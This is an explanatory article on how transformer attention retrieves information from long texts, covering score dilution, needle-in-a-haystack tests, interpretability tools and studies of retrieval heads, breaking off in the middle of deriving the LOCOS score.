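# How Attention Gathers Information from Long Texts and What a Language Model's Intermediate States Hold

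## Background: how a transformer carries information across a long text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most of today's models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer's central operation is attention, which brings information from one place in a text to another. If someone gives a model a two-hundred-page contract and asks for the notice period, attention has to carry information from the relevant clause to the point where the model starts its answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have traced this process in some detail. They also want to know what information the model's internal numbers contain during the process, because those numbers can point to several possible answers before the model settles on one.

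### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), and then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

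*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of this process. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer 20, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the first 20 layers. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this. An intermediate state is the residual stream at one position after one of the middle layers.

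After the last layer, a large matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at a position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. When a model answers a question about a document, it predicts the first token of its answer from the answer position, which is usually the last token of the prompt. Any information in the document that affects this prediction has to reach the vector at the answer position before the last layer.

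Each position can read only itself and earlier positions. If the question comes after the document, the states at the document's tokens are therefore computed before the question appears and are the same whatever it asks. The model can't mark the notice period as important in advance. It can only produce states general enough for some later query to match. Putting the question before the documents avoids this limitation, and Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that it helps. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, they trained a small model to find documents in a very long prompt, but left the question at the end because otherwise the model would have to reprocess the whole collection for every new question.

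### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has four learned matrices; call them Q, K, V and O. From the residual stream xᵢ at the current position i, the head computes a query, qᵢ = Qxᵢ. From the residual stream at every position j that i may read, it computes a key, kⱼ = Kxⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = Vxⱼ. The rest is three lines of arithmetic:

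score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), summing over all positions m ≤ i

output: oᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, summing over all positions j ≤ i

The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The second line is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights sum to one. The output is a weighted average of the values. O converts this average back into the coordinates of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to xᵢ.

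Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices act only in pairs. The score equals xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ/√d, so the product QᵀK determines where the head reads. After reading position j, the head writes OVxⱼ, scaled by the weight, so the product OV determines what information it passes on. These products are called the QK circuit and the OV circuit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition in its survey of the field.

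The split has odd side effects. If a head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because its OV circuit receives only "keep", not the preposition at the position where the head is writing. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their small models. They also found that most of the heads were copiers. In one model, 10 of 12 heads had an OV circuit that mainly raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to.

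A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it always has to attend to something. When no position matches its query, most of the weight tends to go to the first token, which is usually a meaningless start marker. This is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that placed 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers.

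### Information that travels in several hops

A single head moves information once, but a chain of heads can move it in several steps. For example, a head in layer 12 reads states that already include information layers 1 to 11 added from elsewhere in the text.

The textbook case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without feed-forward networks. Suppose the vocabulary splits the name Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text contains the name once, followed later by a second "D". In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to the state at each position some information about the token just before it, so the state at the old "urs" includes the fact that "D" precedes it. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" forms a query that matches states preceded by "D". It therefore attends to the old "urs", its OV circuit copies that token,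 and the model predicts "urs" as the next token. To rule out that the heads were relying on ordinary word statistics, the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

The same mechanism can carry facts across a longer document. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Marta Ruiz, who joined in March, is the treasurer", and the model is asked forty pages later when the treasurer joined. The month could reach the answer through the word "treasurer". A head in an early layer writes the month into the state at that word, and a head in a later layer, working at the answer position with a query that matches "treasurer", reads the month from that state. The answer position never reads the token "March" directly. Information can only move forwards through the text, so if "treasurer" had come before "March", the state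 at "treasurer" could not have held the month, and some later token, perhaps the full stop, would have had to collect both. Each hop also takes at least one layer, because all the heads in a layer read the states produced by the previous layer.

So a model's knowledge of a document is spread across the states of many tokens at many layers, and some of it is in a form that only a particular later head picks up. Induction heads are an unusually clean example. The first models studied lacked feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. But Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, out of the same two parts.

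### Dilution

As a text gets longer, an attention head gives a relevant token less weight, even if the token's score stays just as far above the others. If one relevant token scores 8 higher than each of the other N − 1 tokens, the exponential turns that lead into a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981, so the relevant token's weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1).

| Tokens in the text (N) | Weight of the relevant token at a lead of 8 | Lead it would need for a weight of 0.75 |
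|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The token is as relevant in the last row as in the first, but the attention weight is shared among more tokens. For each tenfold increase in length, the token's score lead must grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep its weight the same.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved the general version, which they call score dilution. If at least m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, the relevant token's attention weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). The example above is the case where Δ = 8 and m = N − 1. They then planted a one-line bug in a code repository and asked Qwen3 models, open-weight models from Alibaba, to find it in contexts of 5 to 10,000 lines. Accuracy dropped sharply as the amount of code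 grew. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Based on the mathematics, this may be because a reasoning token has to fetch the evidence through the same attention, so the share of the signal it can carry is limited by the weight it gives the evidence.

Gollapudi and colleagues measured dilution directly. Their model, with 0.6 billion parameters, receives a question and up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens), and must produce the code number of the right document. The researchers split the output of the attention block in layer 19 into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else. The right document's part was 0.91 times the size of the whole output with 500 documents in the prompt, but only 0.01 times with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only about 36%, so the later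 layers still received a fairly large vector, but it came almost entirely from distractors. Correct answers fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. This was partly because the model was small and the prompts were far longer than those it was trained on, but Google's much larger Gemini-3-flash also fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test.

The worked example is still a caricature, and what it leaves out matters for everything that follows. To begin with, a real layer has many heads, and they do not fail together. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, while the sum of all the heads' scores put it first for only 6%. Individual heads still had the signal when the layer as a whole had nearly lost it. (By 10,000 documents that signal had mostly gone too: at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for only 8%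 of the questions.)

Training can widen the lead of 8, and so can a small adjustment when the model runs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, took a model with 345 million parameters and a training length of 8,192 tokens. As the text grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the average entropy of the model's attention rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats, which is like going from an even spread over about 85 tokens to one over nearly 1,200. They then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position. At 32,000 tokens that factor is only 1.14, but it raised accuracy at finding one particular item among several similar ones from 4% to 97%. In the worked example, the same factor would raise the lead from 8 to 9.1 and the weight at that length from 0.08 to 0.22. The adjustment helped much less on a task that requires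 following a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy rose from 5% to 18%, so fetching one item and putting several together are evidently different problems.

Irrelevant tokens also score differently depending on their position, and those at the start and end of a prompt attract attention whatever their content. On one 4,096-token sample, *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the actual content of the context after standard fine-tuning.

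In many recent models, most layers do not read every earlier token. Some attend only to a local window of recent tokens. With a window of 512 tokens, N in the formula can never exceed 512 and the weight in the example never drops below 0.85. But the layer cannot read anything outside the window directly, so that information has to reach it by another route. Other layers compress the past into a memory of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three such layers for every layer of full attention, and Rizwan and colleagues count 69 such layers out of 93 in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Other designs select a few blocks of text and read only those.

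Restricting what a layer reads keeps its attention concentrated, but the layer may attend to the wrong passage. Hu and colleagues compared two block-selecting designs, HiLS and NSA, whose attention stayed about equally steady as the text grew. At 64,000 tokens, with several similar items in the text, at least one layer of the HiLS model ranked the block with the needed evidence first in 95.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the NSA model. At 128,000 tokens, the HiLS model answered 88% of questions about such texts correctly, and the NSA model answered 2%.

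### Needles, haystacks and the middle of the text

The common way to test long-text retrieval from a model's outputs alone is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a short relevant passage, the needle, at a chosen depth in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks the model for it. Varying the length and depth gives a grid of scores. Strong models now get nearly all of the simple version right, so newer test suites such as RULER add several needles, decoys and chains. Even these can overstate a model's ability. MSA-4B, which its developers trained for very long inputs, is close to perfect on RULER's needle test. But in the document search of Gollapudi and colleagues, where the distractors are plausible answers to real questions, its score fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000.

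The position of information in a prompt matters as well as the prompt's length. Models tend to use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is near the beginning or end, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. This tendency is called "lost in the middle", after *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Liu and colleagues. They moved the document containing the answer to different places among distractor documents, and separately had models look up the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that no model Liu and colleagues examined did equally well at every position.

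Part of the effect seems to come from the architecture. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived mathematically that a transformer has the U-shaped pattern before any training. Early tokens have an advantage under the reading rule because they can feed into every later position, and the last token has an advantage because the residual stream carries its content straight up through the layers. Tokens in between have neither advantage. Chowdhury also compared untrained with trained networks and concluded that standard training does not remove the dip in the middle.

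The U-shaped curve is not fixed. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts, during which its weakness for needles at depths of 30% to 80% shrank substantially. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), Qwen3 models showed the U until the researchers artificially raised attention to the middle passages, which improved accuracy there. The curve is also not always a U. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) collects cases in which the preferred end depends on the model, input length and task. These results are all consistent with a built-in bias that training can strengthen or weaken.

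### Tools for looking inside

A wrong answer on a needle test doesn't show whether attention missed the passage or later layers failed to use the information it retrieved. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes a similar distinction in theory, splitting a model's prediction error into a part due to information its internal representation has lost and a part due to the last step failing to use information that is present. The tools below differ in which of these failures they can detect. A fact is decodable if some outside method can read it from a state, whether or not the model itself uses it.

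An attention map plots the weights of one head, showing which earlier positions it reads from each position. The map alone doesn't establish either that a piece of information is present or that the model uses it. A heavy weight on a resting token moves almost nothing, because the value vectors there tend to be small, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting. Hops cause more trouble, because the map points to the last token that carried the information. In the treasurer example, that would be "treasurer", not "March". Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

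A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some fact from an intermediate state. If it works on new texts, the state contains that fact, but the probe doesn't show whether the model uses it. Hu and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's position in the text. In a HiLS model that receives no explicit position signal, the probes' error was 47% lower than that of a constant guess, compared with 15% lower in the HiLS variant that performed best at long lengths. Between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, positions became easier to predict from the first model's states, while its accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 42% to 1%. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the positions in its training texts. That is plausible, but the probes show only that the states contained position information, and the wider pattern is based on three model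 variants.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to an intermediate state h: lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h)), where U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model performs just before it. The result is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, as if the model had stopped early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. When GPT-2 read "aut", the beginning of "autoregressive", the lens showed "oreceptor" as the continuation in earlier layers and "oregressive" in later ones. Such tokens are called candidate answers, meaning answers that an intermediate state favours to some degree before the model produces its output.

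Anything the lens finds is present in a form close to the model's output, but later layers may not use it. The lens can also miss information that is present. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but at that position the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. Before then, the information must have been at an earlier token or in a form that the unembedding does not pick out. On some other models, the lens fails for much of their depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave nothing interpretable on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the paper's own lens, which uses a trained translation for each layer, gave interpretable results there. Later methods such as the Jacobian lens belong to the same family.

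Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and observing what the model can no longer do. If performance drops, the model was using the component. Ablation showed that attention sinks matter, even though they look like waste on an attention map. When researchers dropped the first few tokens from a model's memory of a long text, its prediction error rose by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of those tokens fixed the problem, as Rizwan and colleagues recount. Ablation is also a natural test for retrieval heads, which fetch relevant content from far back in a text. A null result is weaker evidence, because another head may do the same job as the missing one. A positive result can also mislead, because removing a component may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the damage may not show what the component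 did.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one fact, such as whether the key is in the drawer or in the garage. During the "garage" run, the researcher overwrites the state at one position and layer with the corresponding state from the "drawer" run. If the answer changes to "drawer", the researcher has established both that the state carried the location and that the rest of the model used it. But replacing an entire state also replaces everything else in it that differs between the two runs. To find out which part changed the answer, the researcher has to patch something smaller, such as the output of a single head.

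## Retrieval heads: copying a sentence out of a long document

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy sentences out of a long document and tested how models perform without them. They examined four model families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) with 6 to 34 billion parameters, as well as Mixtral 8x7B, which uses only part of its network for each token. Some were base models, and others had further training for long texts or for chat.

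### A score for copying

One of their needles is the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers hid it in a long unrelated text and asked the models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the needle.

While the model writes its answer, the researchers check every head at every step. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle, and that token is the same one the model writes next. The head's retrieval score for one test is the share of the needle it copies:

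retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle has 10 tokens and there are 10 tests. Four imaginary heads might score as follows.

| Head | Behaviour | Average score | Share of tests in which it copies anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | copies 9 of the 10 tokens every time | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | copies 2 of the 10 tokens every time | 0.2 | 1.0 |
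| C | copies the whole needle in two tests and nothing in the others | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | always attends to the needle, but never to the token the model writes next | 0 | 0 |

Heads B and C have the same score, but B is active in every test and C in only two. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded the figure in the last column, which they call activation frequency.

They ran about 600 tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, which would be roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Between 45% and 73% never copied a needle token. In the conference version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that 0.1% to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

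Some of these heads copied at least one token in every context the researchers tried. There were 12 such heads in a version of Llama-2-7B trained for texts of 80,000 tokens, and 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads were active only for certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

Further training mostly didn't change which heads were retrieval heads. The retrieval scores of Llama 2 and its long-text version had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.87 for Qwen1.5 and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral and Mixtral. The original Llama 2 handles only about 4,000 tokens, so its retrieval heads existed before anyone trained it on long texts. The correlation between model families was close to zero, but that means little because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

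### What happens without these heads

Wu and colleagues then masked (ablated) some of the heads. When they masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in the long-text Llama 2, its needle score fell to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. With the top 50 masked, every model they tested this way scored below 50.

The errors changed as more heads were masked. At first the answers were incomplete, and the model might mention Dolores Park but leave out the sandwich. Later it invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The invented answers were still fluent, so masking had not simply broken the model. Models with no heads masked sometimes failed too. When they copied the wrong passage, the retrieval heads were attending to that passage, and when they invented an answer, the heads were attending mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

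Masking retrieval heads also hurt Mistral-7B-Instruct on a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles. The researchers had GPT-4 write the questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer. F1 was 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100, compared with 56.7 and 55.4 for the same numbers of random heads.

Masking retrieval heads also significantly lowered the model's accuracy when it reasoned step by step in writing on general-knowledge questions, grade-school mathematics and questions that combine several facts, because it missed information in the question. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks. That can't be the whole explanation for the mathematics problems, whose numbers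 appear only in the question. Perhaps other heads can carry information over such short distances, or perhaps the model rarely solved these problems without written reasoning, so its accuracy couldn't fall much further.

The comparison with random heads is also a fairly weak test of whether the damage is specific to copying. Most heads never copy anything, and a random selection may include many that do little on this task. Masking heads that matter just as much for other purposes would be a stronger test.

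A fixed list of top heads is also incomplete. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion separately at each step, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. They then ran each step twice, first to see which heads were copying and then with those heads masked. Masking these heads did far more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list. Some extra damage was inevitable, because the masked heads were exactly those attending to the token the model was about to write. But the result shows that heads with low average scores can matter at particular steps.

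### Choosing heads by the question

The copying criterion applies only while the model is writing its answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how strongly each head attends from the question to the relevant passage. For a question q and a relevant passage p,

query-focused score = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σᵤ aₜᵤ

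where t runs over the tokens of the question, u over the tokens of the passage, and aₜᵤ is the head's attention weight from t to u. If a question has three tokens and they give the passage 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention, the head scores 0.3. The method needs no answer, only a label saying which passage is relevant, and a head no longer has to find the exact next token to get credit.

The researchers picked heads using 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test in which an assistant must answer questions about a long chat history. On the needle test, masking the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, made the model fail almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by Wu and colleagues' score did much less damage. Only 8 heads were on both lists.

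So even copying relies heavily on heads that the copying score ranks low, possibly because copying takes several steps. Some heads may bring information about the passage into the states at the question's tokens, and the heads that copy words may need that information to find the right place. Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand the mechanism.

The heads can also be used as a search tool. The model reads the document and the question, 16 heads score each passage, and the model answers from the top-ranked passages alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, this improved performance by more than 10% over giving the model the full text, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, which tests whether a model can judge if claims about whole books are true. On LongMemEval, the query-focused heads found 85.6% of the relevant passages, compared with 81.5% for the copying heads, 73.2% for all heads together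 and 59.8% for random heads.

Zhang and colleagues selected the new heads with a different scoring rule and more realistic examples, and they measured how much each change contributed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old copying heads found 70.7% of the passages. Heads chosen with the new rule on the old needle test found 79.7%, and heads chosen with both changes found 83.2%, so most of the gain in that model came from the rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two changes contributed about equally.

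### Using the heads to counter dilution

Attention can become diluted as the text grows, even in heads that find the right passage. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task that gives the model a list of links between nodes and asks for the path from one node to another. Each node on the path has only one outgoing link, so every step is a simple lookup. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% with short lists to about 20% at 32,000 tokens.

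The query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but the amount of attention they gave it fell roughly in line with accuracy.

DySCO, which Ye and colleagues built on this finding, uses the ranking to restore the lost attention. Before the model writes each token, DySCO runs only the lower and middle layers and collects the attention weights of the query-focused heads. It averages these weights across heads and blends them with those from earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the averaged attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. Finally, it runs the full model, adding log β to the selected tokens' attention scores in every head.

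Because the softmax takes exponentials, adding log β to a token's score multiplies its weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example, a relevant token with a lead of 8 had a weight of 0.03 in a text of 100,000 tokens. If DySCO selected only that token, with β = 2, its weight would rise to about 0.06.

The method needs no training. It improved Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of realistic reasoning tasks, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER. In the path task, the model's accuracy rose from 19% to 33% at 16,000 tokens, but only from 1% to 2% at 32,000. The method adds about 4% to 6% more computation for an answer of 8,000 tokens to a prompt of 128,000, because most of the computation goes into reading the prompt.

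Ye and colleagues also ran the method with randomly chosen heads. This gave 20% on the path task, hardly better than no intervention, but on LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens it raised the score from 43.4 to 47.0. The query-focused heads raised it to 51.2, so nearly half of that gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. The path task is better evidence that the query-focused heads hold a usable signal about where to read. It doesn't show that these heads also carry the content to the answer, because DySCO strengthens attention to the selected tokens in all heads.

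### Rotary position encoding and retrieval heads

Retrieval heads have to match a query to a key across thousands of tokens, and the way a model represents position could make this harder. The attention formula given earlier doesn't include the distance between tokens. Most open models add it through rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which is proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

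The pairs rotate at different speeds. Pair i turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the length of the vector and θ is a constant called the base. With d = 128 and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. With a base of 500,000, the slowest takes about 2.6 million tokens. Developers often raise the base so that a model can handle longer texts.

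Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether a higher RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming, in which case models with a higher base should have fewer of them. Bayram found 42 in Llama-2-7B (base 10,000), 47 in Llama-3.1-8B (500,000), 87 in OLMo-2-7B (500,000) and 59 in Qwen2.5-7B (1,000,000). All three models with a higher base had more retrieval heads than Llama-2-7B, but the models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

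Masking confirmed that the heads matter in two of the models. Masking its 87 retrieval heads reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on a needle test from 1.00 to 0, and masking 58 heads reduced Qwen2.5's from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect on either model. Other parts of Qwen2.5 could therefore still recover the needle more than half the time.

Bayram then asked which of the rotating dimensions the heads rely on. Chiang and Yogatama had found in 2025 that removing the slow dimensions from retrieval heads harmed long-text question answering, and Bayram repeated the experiment with more controls. In OLMo-2, setting the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in the top 30 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18. Removing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. Removing only 16 dimensions cut accuracy to 0.885, but removing the same dimensions from other heads in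 the same layers had no effect.

The size of the weights in the query matrix poorly predicted which dimensions mattered. Removing the 16 dimensions with the largest weights left accuracy at 1.00, although one theory holds that rotation leaves some dimensions nearly useless and that these are the ones with small weights. Rotary encoding therefore doesn't seem to degrade retrieval heads in any simple way, and the heads depend on part of it.

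Bayram's explanation is that the slow dimensions encode long-range position. They may instead matter because they let a head match the content of a query and a key at any distance. In OLMo-2, the 16 slowest dimensions turn by less than 3 degrees over the 4,096 tokens of the test, so they barely encode position. The slow dimensions also help the models predict ordinary text. Removing 16 of them from the top retrieval heads worsened this prediction by 10% in Qwen2.5 and 0.9% in OLMo-2.

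### From copying to long-context use

The masking experiments support the narrow claim that several models can't reliably copy from a long text without a small set of heads. The title of Wu and colleagues' paper makes the broader claim that these heads explain whether a model stays factual over long contexts. How far that claim holds depends partly on what the copying score can detect.

The score counts only the position with the highest weight, so a head that puts 40% of its attention on the first token as a sink and 30% on the correct word gets no credit. The score also treats every token of the needle alike, although the first is the hardest to find. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can match those words to the same words earlier in the text and supply "sandwich" without using the question. A head could therefore score well by continuing a copy that other heads started.

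Bayram's main detector avoids this by checking where each head attends at the answer position, before the model has written anything. Of the heads identified by either this detector or a score based on copying, only 22% in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2 were identified by both. Despite this disagreement, the result about slow dimensions held under both definitions in the two models where Bayram compared them.

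A more serious limit is that the answer has to appear word for word in the text. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, used a task that makes it easy to separate reading from copying. The model receives ten documents and a claim, and must give the numbers of the two documents that support it. It has to read the supporting passages but copies only the document numbers. Zhao and colleagues scored each head for attending to the numbers and separately for attending to the passages. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance, was 0.08 in Llama-3-8B and 0.07 in Mistral-7B. Two question-answering tasks in which the model copies its answer from the text had similarities of 0.84 and 0.87.

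In the citation task, then, the copying score identifies the heads that fetch a label but misses those that find the evidence. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that the score also ignores what a head writes, so it misses heads that turn a passage into an answer the passage doesn't state. The needle test involves retrieving only one sentence at a time, so it doesn't show how models retrieve many items at once.

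Engineers have run into the same limits when trying to save memory. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues suggested keeping the full store only for retrieval heads. According to *PeekKV* (2026), this largely preserves performance on tasks that are mainly recall, but on other tasks, other heads are among the most important too. The important heads also change within a single task, between reading the prompt and writing the answer.

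Having the right heads also doesn't guarantee good performance. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the same model on real and on artificial examples. Training on artificial data often produced retrieval heads in the same places, but those models performed worse on real questions. In one case, they patched the outputs of the shared heads from the model trained on real data into a model trained on a purely symbolic lookup task. The second model's F1 on real questions rose from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when they patched random heads. In other cases, the same operation did not help or lowered the score. A head can therefore pass the copying test in both models and still work much better in one of them.

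Zhang and colleagues' results on CLIPPER show that a model can find the relevant chapters and still often misjudge claims about them. The query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters among their top five, and those of Llama-3.1-70B placed 98.2%. When each model judged the claims using its own top five chapters, the 3B model scored 24.4% and the 70B model scored 74.1%.

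## Finding an answer the text implies but does not state

Some questions about a document require a model to combine a passage with something it learned in training. If a story says that a character lives next to the Eiffel Tower, a reader can conclude that the character has been to Paris, even if the story never mentions the city. Wu and colleagues' copying score can miss the attention heads that help answer such questions. Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, which measures how strongly each head's output favours the correct answer. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1-32B.

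### A needle test with almost no shared words

In an ordinary needle test, the question and the needle usually share words, and a head can find the needle by matching them. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in *NOLIMA*. In one pair, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. The test has 58 such pairs.

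Gema and colleagues use a version of the example in which the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is again "Yuki". Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question asks who has been to Paris. The name is in the needle, but the text doesn't state the link between Yuki and Paris.

The name can reach the answer the same way the month does in the treasurer example. "Yuki" comes before "Tower", so an early head can write the name into the state at "Tower", and a later head can read it there without attending to "Yuki". If the needle were "The Eiffel Tower is next to where Yuki lives", the state at "Yuki", or at some later token, would have to hold information about the tower. Modarressi and colleagues tested both word orders.

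A head that attends to "Tower" while the model writes "Yuki" adds nothing to its copying score, because the two tokens differ. Gema and colleagues found that the highest average copying score of any head fell from 0.97 on an ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to this mismatch, but some of it may arise because the score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that a head copies. If the needle has 12 tokens and the answer is a name of one or two tokens, a head that copied the whole name would score at most 0.17. The drop alone therefore doesn't show how often heads attend to the name.

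### How an attention map can mislead

Gema and colleagues use two heads that read from the needle to show the problem. The values are illustrative, and the last column gives the amount each head adds to the logit of "Yuki" from a single needle token.

| Head | Attention weight | Push towards "Yuki" per unit of attention | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
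| B | 0.08 | about 16 | 1.3 |

Head B contributes far more to the answer than head A, even though the attention map shows head A attending to the needle almost four times as much. Head A's OV circuit writes nothing that favours "Yuki". It might write almost nothing at all, or something that only later layers can use.

Gema and colleagues describe head B's OV circuit as transforming the landmark into the answer. But the circuit's matrices are the same for every text and contain no information about where Yuki lives, so the circuit can't link the two by itself. If head B reads from "Tower", the state there must already include Yuki's name, or something from which the circuit can produce it. The attention map correctly shows which position head B reads, but the state at that position can contain more than the word printed there.

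*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed scaling each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head transfers. This scaling would expose head A if its output were tiny, but not if it wrote a large vector unrelated to "Yuki". To detect the second case, a researcher also needs to know the vector's direction.

### Deriving the LOCOS score

The derivation starts from the attention formulas in the background section. A head's output at position i is a sum over all the positions it reads, so it splits into one part for each source position j:

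oᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · OVxⱼ

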